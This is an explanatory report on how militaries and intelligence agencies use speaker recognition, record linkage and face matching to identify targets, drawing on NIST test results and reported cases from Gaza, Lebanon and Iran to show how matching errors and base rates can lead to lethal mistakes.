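# Automated identification of enemies from voice and database matches, and the risk of lethal error

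## What a machine claims when it identifies an enemy

In automated identification of enemies, armed forces and intelligence agencies use software to work out who is speaking on an intercepted call, which database record matches a person or building, or who behaves like a known fighter. Journalists have reported such software in Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the US military relied on a data-fusion program, the Maven Smart System, to pick out priority targets in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The output goes to analysts and commanders, who may order a strike based on it, so a wrong match can kill the wrong person.

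The software produces a number or a line on a screen. That output becomes a claim about the world when somebody reads it as one, and a single strike usually depends on several such claims.

### One call, from collection to strike

Suppose an intelligence agency records a forty-second phone call in which a man says that "the delivery" will come tonight. The agency has a file on K., the commander of a rocket unit, and wants to know whether K. is the caller. This example is invented, but the order of events roughly follows the stage-by-stage account of targeting in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

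The recording arrives with a phone number, a handset identifier, a time and a rough position. Analysts call a number, SIM card, handset or account a "selector" when they use it to represent a person. Treating the number as K. assumes that K. is holding the phone, which an analyst can test by finding out who else uses the phone.

Software then turns the speech into text and translates it. Fortune (2025) cites an Israeli intelligence officer who says the military does this with calls, texts and audio messages on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and can then cross-check the results. The translated transcript is a claim about what the man said and what he meant. For example, "the delivery" could mean a rocket or a refrigerator. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military software, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that a poorly trained system may flag harmless local expressions. If a linguist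 who knows the dialect is available, they can listen to the recording.

Next, a program compares the caller's voice with K.'s voiceprint, a stored mathematical summary of how he sounds, and returns a score. RUSI advises analysts to corroborate a machine identification with another kind of intelligence, such as phone signals or a human informant, unless the certainty is close to 100 per cent, and preferably even then.

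Once the agency has a probable name, software links the phone number to other records, such as a second SIM card, a car or an address. It may also compare the man's contacts and movements with those of people already listed as threats. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) calls the result a threat profile. At both steps, a person can check the underlying records to see whether the car's registered owner has the same birth date as the phone's buyer, or whether the man calls fighters because he commands them or because one of them is his son. A position fix then places the phone in a particular house, and a drone crew can watch the door to see who comes out.

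An analyst who accepts all this nominates K. as a target. The nomination goes either into a target bank for later or straight up the chain of command. Planners there choose a weapon and a time, estimate how many bystanders will die and take legal advice before a commander decides. In US practice, target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target, and target validation checks whether attacking it would be legal and serve the commander's aims. Vetting is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

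After a strike, someone should establish who was killed. RUSI argues that this information should go back into the models, which otherwise repeat their mistakes, but it found no indication that the Israeli military was doing this in Gaza. More simply, no one can count the wrong identifications without finding out who was in the house.

A real case resembles the imaginary one. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, relaying the New York Times, describes how Israeli intelligence at first failed to find Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza, then intercepted his calls and used an AI audio tool to locate him. An airstrike on 31 October 2023 killed him and, by that account, around 50 other Hamas members. Human rights organisations later reported more than 125 civilian deaths in the same period. On the published account, the software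 found the right man, so misidentification did not cause the civilian deaths around Biari, and a perfect matching system would not have prevented them.

### Four claims in one file

By the time K.'s file reaches the commander, it contains four claims, and people tend to use the word "identified" for all of them. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The identity claim is that the caller is the man in the record. The status claim is that the caller is a fighter. The location claim is that he is in this house now. The function claim is about how the building is used, for example that it is a command post and not a family home or a clinic.

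The caller may really be K., but K. may have left the unit years ago, now run the village water supply and have made the call from somewhere else. A similar dispute over a man's role surrounds the killing of Ahmad Turmus, 62, in south Lebanon in February 2026. His family told the Los Angeles Times that an Israeli officer rang him shortly beforehand and addressed him by name, so there is little doubt that the military had the man it was looking for. The family described him as a former fighter who had moved to administrative work, and the newspaper calls him a noncombatant member of Hezbollah. Israel said that he was working on "military and financial matters" to rebuild the organisation. Better voice or face matching would not settle this dispute about his role.

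A machine can correctly identify someone as a fighter but get the wrong fighter. Suppose the caller is K.'s driver, also a fighter, who sounds like him. If the attacker accepts more civilian deaths when the target is more senior, mistaking the driver for K. raises the number the attacker will accept. RUSI relays an allegation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that Israeli commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior one. The Israeli military says that it observes proportionality in its strikes.

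The location claim may be the only correct one in the file, if the caller is K.'s cousin, a schoolteacher, at home in an ordinary house. The location claim can also be the one that is wrong. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats an anonymous source's statement to +972 that he had often taken part in attacks on a house when "the person wasn't even home". The building may well be the unit's command post, even though the caller was a plumber who has since left. Or the claim about the building's function may be out of date, as with the primary school in Minab, Iran, that US forces struck on the first day of the war, apparently on the basis of old intelligence about a naval base.

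Each of the four claims can also be wrong separately. If each were right 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Real errors are probably not independent. One phone number filed under the wrong name can make the identity, status and location all wrong, and the file will look consistent because every part of it describes the same wrong man.

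### Verifying, searching and classifying

The kind of question the software is used to answer matters as much as the kind of claim it makes. Verification compares a voice sample with the record of one named person, such as K., to check whether he is the speaker. A search compares a sample with a large store of records to find whose voice it is. Classification tests whether a stranger resembles the members of a group, without looking for a particular person.

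Searching is riskier than verifying, even with the same program, because each additional comparison could produce a false match. If a voice system wrongly matches two different speakers once in every 1,000 comparisons, a single check against K.'s voiceprint will rarely produce a false match, but comparing the same recording with 10,000 other people's voiceprints will produce about ten. Even if the agency has never recorded the caller, somebody's voiceprint will be the closest in the store. Face databases are far bigger. Wood and colleagues note that Clearview AI, which has offered its facial recognition to Ukraine, claims to hold 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media.

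Classification produces a status claim, rather than the identity claim that verification and search produce. Whether the voice is K.'s is a matter of fact, but the right answer about someone's status depends on what counts as membership and on whom the software's builders used as examples. Lavender, an Israeli database that reportedly scored Gaza residents for links to militant groups, and SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers, are both classification systems. Vasji Badalic, a criminologist in Slovenia, asked where "they put the threshold" between combatants and civilians, telling the Los Angeles Times that relatives, propagandists and people who handle money can have communication patterns similar to those of combatants.

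### Counting the errors

A match score measures how closely a new sample (a voice, a name, a face) resembles a stored one. A score of 0.9 does not by itself mean a 90 per cent chance that both samples belong to the same person. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system or its user treats a person as identified.

Imagine that a system screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 really are targets. The numbers are invented.

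| | Real targets | Not targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of targets among everyone searched, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. The 49 people the system wrongly flags are false positives, or false alarms. The two targets it fails to flag are false negatives, or misses. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets who are flagged, which is 49 of 980, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets, which is 18 of 67, or about 27 per cent.

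This system flags nine in ten targets and only 5 per cent of everyone else, yet nearly three in four of the people it flags are not targets. Its error rate could accurately be given as 5 per cent, the share of non-targets it flags, or as 73 per cent, the share of its flags that are wrong. The difference is very large for the people in the houses, but readers cannot tell which figure a press report means if it gives a single "error rate" without saying what it is a share of.

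Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more targets. If the user demands a closer match, the system might flag only 10 of the innocent people but also only 12 of the targets. Precision would rise to about 55 per cent, but the system would miss eight targets instead of two. Whoever sets the threshold is in effect deciding how many wrong names to accept for each right one. RUSI supposes that the Israeli military has some such threshold for strikes, and argues that a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

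### Recommending a target and selecting one

All the software described so far gives its output to people. It is usually called decision support, and it differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects its own target. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive describes them as systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". According to the same directive, as quoted by Just Security, a semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

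The United Nations expert group's draft text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), draws a similar line. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 countries agreed to spend two more years on an international instrument, though without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. If the draft's wording survives, the instrument will not cover a program that names K. to an officer who then orders an ordinary guided bomb, because the officer made the selection.

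How much of the selection the officer made is a separate question. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Maven as classifying targets, recommending weapons and generating strike packages, which leaves people mainly to approve the results. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls selection without human intervention the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon, and finds it striking that diplomats have paid so little attention to what selecting a target means. Wood and colleagues add that programs that only process intelligence can make exactly the same mistakes as programs that nominate targets. The difference is that nomination is closer to the strike and allows a person to hand the program the decision about who might die.

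### What the evidence rests on

Most of these systems are secret, so the quality of the evidence varies a good deal.

Anonymous officers are the main source on the Israeli programs. Wood and colleagues say information on Lavender comes primarily from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. These witnesses are most reliable about their own work, such as how long they spent on each name. Their accounts are weaker on how the software worked internally or how often it was wrong across a whole campaign, because few of them were in a position to see this. The Israeli military replies that its tools only help analysts manage intelligence and do not pick out terrorists. RUSI concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

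Unpublished inquiries are even harder to use, because the public learns about them through people who describe them selectively. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and others familiar with the campaign blame humans rather than AI for the strike in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries a Bloomberg account in which investigators list over-reliance on AI among the causes. Both accounts could be partly right. The Pentagon says its investigation is still going on.

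Leaked documents, such as the agency slides on SKYNET, are useful because they were not written for the public, but they may describe a trial or a sales pitch to superiors, and they go out of date. Official directives are reliable about what the rules require but contain little about how staff apply them at night with a long queue of names. Company brochures deserve the least weight. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, the firm behind Maven, without scrutiny. Published laboratory tests give measured error rates because the testers know who was speaking, but the recordings are rarely as bad as an intercepted call from a war zone.

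## Identifying a speaker by voice

Outsiders can judge voice comparison software better than they can judge most of the other software behind K.'s file, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run open tests of voice comparison since 1996. Universities and companies run their programs on recordings whose speakers NIST knows, and NIST scores the answers. Most of the programs go through the same steps.

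### From a recording to a score

A program first removes the silence from a recording. If two people talk on one channel, it also has to separate their speech. When it separates them incorrectly, it compares K.'s voice with a mixture of two men's voices.

A speaker-recognition system converts speech into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector. The baseline system in *TELVID* (Jones, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures the energy in 80 frequency bands and passes the measurements to a neural network, which reduces them to a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network to produce similar vectors for the same speaker, whatever the words, and different vectors for different speakers. A six-second call and a sixty-second call yield vectors of the same length, so a computer can compare them directly.

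This vector is the voiceprint. The name suggests a fingerprint, but speakers can change how they talk. James Wayman, a voice recognition expert, told The Intercept that the name can mislead people because it implies something physical when the information is behavioural.

The simplest way to compare two vectors is to take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Jones and colleagues instead use a statistical model of how much one person's vectors vary between recordings and how much vectors vary between people. Such a model can discount differences such as those caused by a new handset.

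Some voices score fairly high against nearly everybody, so many systems normalise the score. They compare the caller with a set of unrelated speakers too, and calculate

z = (s − μ) / σ

where s is the caller's score against K., μ is his average score against the strangers and σ is the spread of those scores. Say the caller scores 0.62 against K. If he averages 0.30 against strangers with a spread of 0.08, then z is 4 and the match stands out. If he averages 0.50 with the same spread, z is only 1.5. The correction doesn't always help. Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, found it ineffective on NIST's newest test.

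### From a score to a decision

A normalised score still doesn't tell an analyst how strongly the voice points to K. For that the system needs a likelihood ratio, which compares how often such a score turns up when K. is speaking with how often it turns up when somebody else is. In the plan for its 2024 evaluation, NIST (2024) requires every program to report the natural logarithm of this ratio:

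LLR = ln [ P(recording | target is speaking) / P(recording | target is not speaking) ]

Suppose that a given score occurs in 20 per cent of comparisons where K. really is the speaker and in 0.1 per cent of comparisons with other men. The likelihood ratio is 200, so the analyst multiplies the odds he gave that the caller was K. before hearing the voice by 200. If he already thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the caller was K., he should now be about 99.5 per cent sure. If K. was one of 1,000 men equally likely to have made the call, he should be only about 17 per cent sure after the same match. An agency that searches a million callers for one voice starts from far lower odds.

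The ratio also depends on who the alternative speaker is. If K.'s brother would get the same score in 10 per cent of comparisons, the evidence for K. over his brother is only 2 to 1, rather than 200 to 1.

The last step is to set the threshold for declaring a match. NIST assumes that the target is speaking in 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, and it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally serious. The best thresholds are then likelihood ratios of 99 and 199. Under the first assumption, a recording that just meets the threshold has a 50 per cent chance of coming from somebody else. That is acceptable for choosing which calls a linguist should hear next, but it would be unsuitable for choosing whom to bomb. If an agency counted a false alarm as 100 times worse than a miss, the same formula would raise the threshold from 99 to 9,900.

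All of this assumes that the likelihood ratio is right. Engineers turn raw scores into likelihood ratios through a step called calibration, which uses scores from speakers they already know. In *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues had 20 known speakers from the test population. One of their systems had an error of 0.637 on NIST's scale when they calibrated it on speakers it had not used for tuning, but 1.030 when they calibrated it on speakers it had already adapted to. Ignoring the recordings and rejecting every match would give an error of 1, so the second version did worse than that, even though it could tell voices apart as well as the first. An agency that checks its software mainly on the few targets it knows best could make the same mistake without noticing.

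### The newest NIST test

As of January 2026, NIST's most recent speaker recognition evaluation was SRE24, held in 2024, according to the speaker recognition workshop Odyssey 2026 (2026). *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams from 26 sites took part.

The recordings are unusually relevant to this report. Jones and colleagues collected phone calls and videos from about 300 people in Tunisia who spoke Tunisian Arabic and also North African French, English or both. The test samples contained about 5 to 60 seconds of speech, so K.'s forty-second call would fall within that range. The stored samples were about 10, 30 or 60 seconds long, and a program received either one or three of them. The rules forbade the teams to listen to the recordings.

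Teams usually summarise their results as an equal error rate, which is the false alarm rate at the threshold where it equals the miss rate. Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) published results for single networks in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, and Villalba and colleagues published results for combinations of five systems. In the table, "fixed" means that a team could train only on data that NIST specified, and "open" means that it could add other data.

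| System | Training data | Equal error rate on SRE24 |
|---|---|---|
| Barahona and colleagues, weakest single network | Fixed | 14.40% |
| Jones and colleagues, baseline | Not part of the contest | 12.75% |
| Barahona and colleagues, best single network | Open | 6.47% |
| Villalba and colleagues, combined system | Fixed | 5.96% |
| Villalba and colleagues, combined system | Open | 3.60% |

The "96 per cent accurate" that a vendor could fairly advertise for the last system is a poor guide to how it performs in use. If K. made 100 of 10,000 calls, the system, at the threshold where its two error rates are equal, would miss about 4 of his calls and wrongly attribute about 356 other people's calls to him. That is about 360 mistakes, compared with 100 for a program that always answered "not K."

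Nobody would run the system at that threshold under those conditions, and NIST used the stricter thresholds in the plan. At those, the system's average cost was 0.366, a little over a third of the cost of rejecting everything. To reach that figure, it must have accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the strangers and missed more than 3.6 per cent of the real targets. The equal error rate is useful for ranking laboratories' systems, but an analyst assessing a match needs the false alarm rate at the agency's threshold, on recordings like the one he has. No intelligence agency publishes that rate.

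### What makes the errors worse

Telephone audio is a large part of the problem. A conventional phone channel carries 8,000 samples a second, which removes all sound above 4,000 hertz, and mobile networks then compress what remains. Barahona and colleagues tried one publicly available model that had an equal error rate of 0.76 per cent on a standard set of clips from online video and 8.06 per cent on SRE24. Compression isn't the only difference between the two tests, but the gap suggests that error rates measured on online video are a poor guide to accuracy on intercepted calls.

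Speaker recognition is also less accurate when the two recordings are of different kinds. An agency might well have K.'s voice only from a propaganda video and want to match it to a phone call. Villalba and colleagues recalibrated their system after the contest and measured an equal error rate of 2.98 per cent when both recordings were of the same kind and 3.77 per cent when one came from a call and the other from a video. At the thresholds actually used, the mismatch raised the detection cost by 46 per cent. More training data improved accuracy in both cases but left the gap almost unchanged. Cumani and colleagues found that calibrating separately for such conditions could reduce the effect of the mismatch.

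Villalba and colleagues found that a change of language raised a weighted measure of speaker-recognition errors by only 5 to 12 per cent. Switching from Arabic to French on the phone therefore gives little protection against identification, at least for bilingual Tunisians.

Short samples contain fewer of the sounds that distinguish one speaker from another, and part of the team scored anything under 15 seconds separately. The length of the stored sample seems to matter less. Greenberg and colleagues report that some systems did better with three 10-second stored samples than with three 60-second ones, and that the differences were smaller than expected. If that holds for real intercepts, an agency may gain little by collecting hours more of K.'s speech, and a six-second call remains a bad basis for identifying anyone.

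Noise is harder to judge from SRE24. Jones and colleagues asked their volunteers to make half of their calls in noisy places, but only 20 per cent of the calls were noisy. The calls also contain little stress, because the volunteers were paid to chat with friends and relatives in peacetime. People who are frightened, shouting or out of breath speak louder and at a higher pitch, and a network trained on relaxed conversation may treat the change as a different speaker. That would mostly produce misses. But if the stored sample and the new call both contain shouting, two strangers may sound more alike than usual.

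Relatives are the most worrying case for a targeting officer. Brothers often share anatomy, accent and habits of speech, and are also the people most likely to answer each other's phones. NIST reports its results by sex, type of recording and language, but not by kinship, so it gives no error rate for brothers. The strangers in its test are all the same sex as the target, which makes the test harder than one on random pairs, but most strangers are still easier to tell apart than a man and his brother.

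Recordings from the population concerned are also scarce. Barahona and colleagues note that most of the phone recordings NIST supplied for training are in English, although the set covers more than 50 languages. The open-condition system in Villalba and colleagues' paper was also trained on about 400 additional Tunisian Arabic speakers and thousands of voices from online video, and it made far fewer errors than the fixed-condition system. An agency that has tapped a territory's phones for years may have many more relevant recordings than any university. But calibration requires recordings whose speakers someone has verified. If the agency labels recordings by phone number, it will attribute some calls from shared phones to the wrong person.

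### Disguised and cloned voices

Some targets disguise their voices. According to The Intercept, US analysts noticed in 2007 that the voices of two suspected al-Qaeda associates lay outside the normal human range, and they later heard similar distortion in audio from Yemen, Afghanistan and Iraq. By 2010 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had software that searched for modified voices, and it found at least 80 examples in more than a million pieces of audio from Yemen.

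Cloning is the harder problem, because a clone is built to sound like a particular man. The likelihood ratio compares "K. is speaking" with "some other person is speaking". A machine imitating K. fits neither description, and a good imitation will get a high score. An informer with a grudge, or K.'s own unit, could in principle play a clone of K.'s voice over a phone in someone else's house, though this scenario is hypothetical.

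Detection programs look for traces that speech generators leave in the sound. In published tests, they generally do well on fakes from generators like those in their training data and noticeably worse on those from unfamiliar generators. Phone compression also hides some of the traces. Detectors miss some fakes and flag some real speech, so "no sign of cloning" is weak evidence that a short call on a bad line is real. An analyst would do better to check whether K. could have been at that phone at that time.

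### The NSA's voiceprints

The NSA was using automatic speaker recognition by 2003, according to The Intercept, which drew on internal newsletters that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. One of them, *Technology that Identifies People by the Sound of Their Voices* (Cusmariu, 2018), dates from January 2006 and became public in 2018. In it, an NSA technical director wrote that the agency had confirmed a recorded voice as Saddam Hussein's, "contrary to prevalent beliefs", and that Osama bin Laden's voice was unmistakable across several broadcasts. The agency also made a voiceprint of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, then a senior al-Qaeda figure, and used it to recognise him in online audio files.

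Saddam and bin Laden had left plenty of speech that everyone agreed was theirs, which made them easier to identify. For the commander of a rocket unit, the agency may have to build the voiceprint from calls on a number it believes is his. If his brother-in-law made those calls, the software will match the brother-in-law's next call to the commander's name. This happens because the software can only establish that two recordings contain the same voice, and the name depends on how someone labelled the first recording.

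A program called Voice in Real Time, or Voice RT, extended the method from famous men to bulk traffic. According to newsletters from 2006, it identified the speaker, language, sex and dialect of an intercepted call and alerted analysts when a call met criteria they had set. By 2010 it could process more than 25 foreign languages. In Afghanistan the agency combined voice analysis with maps to find groups of phone masts where people spoke Arabic, which apparently led it to new al-Qaeda training camps. The agency treated a language uncommon in the area as a sign that fighters might be there, so it did not need to recognise any individual speaker. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, once ran a system built for use against a network of Afghan drug traffickers on the calls of "a whole zip code" to find more targets.

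It is hard to say how well any of this worked. Staff wrote the newsletters for colleagues and reported more successes than failures, and The Intercept warns that it can be difficult to tell announcements in them from working capabilities. Cusmariu claimed that the technology was more robust and consistent than human listeners, but he gave no error rates. He credited it to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which also helped build the system that Villalba and colleagues entered in SRE24. The NIST figures are therefore a reasonable rough guide to what a well-funded agency could do with public methods, though not to what it can do with its own data.

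In the memo's most instructive case, the FBI was questioning a man in Iraq and urgently wanted to know whether he was Abu Hakim, a wanted terrorist. The NSA compared his voice with Abu Hakim's and found no statistical reason to believe they matched. A linguist who was a native speaker agreed. The FBI later arrested the man anyway, on other incriminating evidence.

The voice comparison settled, as far as it could, that he was not Abu Hakim. It had no bearing on whether he belonged to an armed group under his own name. The memo does not describe the other evidence, so readers cannot judge how good it was.

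Cusmariu also mentions detainees whom voice comparison ruled out as specific suspects. This is probably the safest use of the technology. A clear mismatch on decent recordings can stop an agency from punishing one man for another man's record, and if the mismatch is wrong, the agency loses a lead.

### Locating Ibrahim Biari

The best-known audio tool in the war in Gaza seems to have been meant for locating callers rather than recognising their voices. Israeli intelligence used it to search for Biari, the Hamas commander killed by an airstrike in the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023. According to the New York Times account, as relayed by other outlets, the tool gave an approximate location for his calls. The Week's *Ethical concerns dominate Israel's expansive use of AI in Gaza* (2025) also reports that the system identified his location through intercepted calls. Neither account describes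 the tool distinguishing Biari's voice from others, so the case is no evidence for or against the accuracy of speaker recognition.

An approximate location is a serious matter in Jabaliya camp, one of the most crowded places in Gaza. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian deaths, counts between 126 and 143 civilians killed in the strike, 69 of them children. Airwars also notes that munitions experts told the Guardian the Israeli military had used 2,000-pound bunker-busting bombs. The Federal's *The damage at Jabaliya camp* reports Israel's explanation that an underground Hamas installation collapsed and brought down nearby buildings. A Hamas spokesman rejected the Israeli military's account and accused it of trying to justify a crime against civilians. Nothing published shows how much the imprecise location, rather than the choice of bombs or the tunnels, contributed to the death toll.

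The number of fighters killed alongside Biari is also uncertain. The Week reports that the strike killed 50 other people whom the military classed as combatants. But The Federal reported at the time that the military said it had killed 50 militants when ground troops took a stronghold in west Jabalia on the same day as the strike. The matching figures may be a coincidence, or a later account may have attached the number to the wrong event.

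### What the caller said

Even a correct voice match doesn't establish what the speaker was talking about. In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into Israel's use of American technology, which the Irish Examiner ran as *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*. The reporters saw internal company documents and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and more than a dozen current and former technology company workers. Most of the interviewees spoke anonymously.

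One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. He did not say how many, so his account shows that such mistakes happen but not how often.

Spoken Arabic is hard for such software to transcribe. People in Gaza speak a dialect that differs a good deal from the written standard, and programs have less transcribed dialect than written Arabic to learn from. In Palestinian speech, only the final sound separates "biddi" ("I want") from "biddish" ("I don't want"), and a bad line can easily blur the difference. An error in the transcript then passes into the translation, where it looks like an ordinary Hebrew sentence, with no garbled word to make the reader suspicious.

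OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can also make up text that nobody spoke, including violent rhetoric. Joshua Kroll, who teaches at the US Naval Postgraduate School and was speaking for himself, asked whether anyone should base such decisions on text that a program may have invented. The investigation establishes that the Israeli military made heavy use of transcription and translation tools, but the company data that the reporters reviewed does not specify which OpenAI models it used. Nor does the investigation establish that an invented sentence ever reached a target file.

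The officer who described the Microsoft system said that it could find conversations in which people give each other directions, and that the military could then cross-reference these with its own systems to pinpoint locations. If the program mistranslates a street or landmark in such a conversation, it may produce a wrong address.

In the same investigation, an officer said that the information attached to a person's profile is sometimes wrong, and that the system once misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. People often cite this as a translation error, but the published account doesn't establish that, and the software may have misinterpreted a list of names. In either case, the system could have identified the students correctly and still been wrong to classify them as potential militants. Matching every name to the right person would have made that error more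 dangerous.

A profile also shows when an intercepted call took place and the names and numbers of the people on it. Listening to the original audio or opening the translated transcript takes an extra step. The Israeli military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any phone conversation translated from Arabic that it uses to identify a target. The military can have this rule even if the profile doesn't show the audio or transcript directly. The value of the review depends largely on whether the officer listens to the call. An officer who listens may catch a lost negation or an invented threat, but one who only reads the Hebrew text will miss both.

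The military also said that AI tools make its intelligence "more accurate and more effective", that they do not produce more targets at the expense of accuracy, and that they have often helped it reduce civilian casualties. It declined to answer detailed questions about the American products, and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said that it has no partnership with the Israeli military and that its policies forbid customers to use its products to develop weapons or harm people. But according to the documents, the military bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so it could have used them without a direct partnership. About a year before the investigation appeared, OpenAI had replaced its ban on military use with terms that allow "national security use cases that align with our mission".

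## Matching people and places to database records

A correct voice match gives an agency a name. To connect that name to K.'s house, second phone or face, somebody has to decide which entries in the agency's other databases are about him. Statisticians call this record linkage, and census offices and hospitals were doing it long before armies had software for it. Mistakes are hard to notice because a wrong link adds detail to a file, which makes it look more convincing.

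### How record linkage works

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). A program puts two sets of records into the same format and compares them in pairs, field by field: name, alias, date of birth, address, phone number. For each field it needs two probabilities. One, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks mistype. The other, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different people, which is fairly high for a common name and tiny for a phone number. An agreement then earns the weight

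w = log₂ (m / u)

and a disagreement earns log₂ [(1 − m) / (1 − u)], which is usually negative. The program adds up the weights. Each one is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so adding them amounts to multiplying the ratios.

Fellegi and Sunter proposed two score thresholds for matching records. The program links pairs that score above the upper threshold, rejects pairs that score below the lower one and passes the rest to a clerk. If an agency removes the clerk's review to save time, only one threshold remains, and the program links or rejects every doubtful pair without anyone checking it.

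### Two men called Khaled al-Najjar

Say K.'s full name is Khaled al-Najjar. His file gives a birth year of 1984, a town and a phone number. A housing register lists a "Khalid Alnajar", born in 1984, in the same town but with a different phone number. The two names have the same spelling in Arabic, but two clerks wrote them differently in Latin letters.

A program that required identical spelling would miss the link. Most linkage software therefore tolerates small differences, for example by counting how many letters must change to turn one spelling into the other. Changing one letter turns Khaled into Khalid, but changing one letter also turns Khalid into Khalil, which is a different name. A more tolerant comparison matches more strangers to K.

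In this invented example, the register covers 100,000 men, and one in 500 of them has K.'s name in some spelling.

| Field | Result | Chance if same man | Chance if different men | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Agrees | 95% | 0.2% | 475 | +8.9 |
| Year of birth | Agrees | 90% | 2.5% | 36 | +5.2 |
| Town | Agrees | 80% | 20% | 4 | +2.0 |
| Phone number | Differs | 50% | Almost 100% | 0.5 | −1.0 |
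| All four | | | | 34,200 | +15.1 |

Despite the ratio of 34,200 to 1, the chance that the Khalid in the register is K. is only about 25 per cent. About 200 men in the register share K.'s name, about five of those share his birth year, and about one of the five lives in his town, so the agency should expect one stranger who fits this well. K.'s own entry has only a 34 per cent chance of looking like this (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). The 25 per cent is 0.34 / (0.34 + 1).

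If only one man in 50,000 shared the name, the same agreements would make the link about 97 per cent certain. Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, but families tend to live near each other, so name and town can be related. If half of all the Khaled al-Najjars live in K.'s town, agreement on the town is worth much less, and the chance that the link is correct falls from 25 per cent to about 12 per cent.

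Arabic full names often include the names of the father and grandfather, which makes a match more reliable, and an identity number is nearly conclusive. But people on intercepted calls rarely give their full name or identity number. They are more likely to use a nickname such as Abu Ahmad, "father of Ahmad", which thousands of men may share.

### Shared names and matched faces

The best-documented case of a mistaken name led to detention rather than a strike. On the last day of 2003, Macedonian border officers took Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, off a bus because his name resembled that of Khalid al-Masri, a man whom US investigators had connected with the September 11 hijackers. The CIA flew el-Masri to Afghanistan and held him for about four months before releasing him. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Macedonia for its part in his treatment. His captors had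 time to discover that his passport was genuine, which a missile strike would not have allowed.

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, for its 2024 investigation of Lavender, that the database sometimes flagged Gaza residents whose name and nickname were identical to a militant's. They did not say how many such cases there were. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters whom the military may attack.

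Comparing faces should avoid the problem of shared names. The software turns each face into a vector, much as speaker recognition does with a voice, and searches a database of known faces for the closest match. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli military intelligence was using facial recognition in Gaza, with Google Photos and software from the Israeli company Corsight. Officers told the newspaper that Corsight's software struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces, and that it had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas members. They gave no error rate. Even a low rate would produce many errors over time at a checkpoint, where the software tries to match every passer-by.

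On 19 November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint told the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, who was carrying his three-year-old son, to step out of the crowd. Three Israeli intelligence officials told the New York Times that cameras had recognised his face and a program had then found him on a list of wanted people. He says that he has no ties to Hamas, and that soldiers beat him and interrogated him for two days. The military said at the time that it had questioned him and others because of intelligence about contacts between civilians and armed groups, and that it had released him.

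According to the officials, the software recognised him correctly, although people often cite his detention as a failure of facial recognition. The entry listing him as wanted was doubtful, and a more accurate camera would only have made his identification more reliable.

### When a phone stands in for a person

An agency that can't see a man's face or hear his voice may track his phone, but the phone no longer shows where he is once he gives it to someone else. One officer told +972 that when a target gave his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, the military would bomb that person at home with his family. He said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. As with other officers' accounts, the cases he saw himself are better evidence than his estimate of how common they were.

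Records that link phones to people go out of date faster in war, as people flee, lose their phones and lend them to relatives. If 3 per cent of phones in a territory passed to a new user each month, about one attribution in six would be wrong after six months, even if every one was right at the start.

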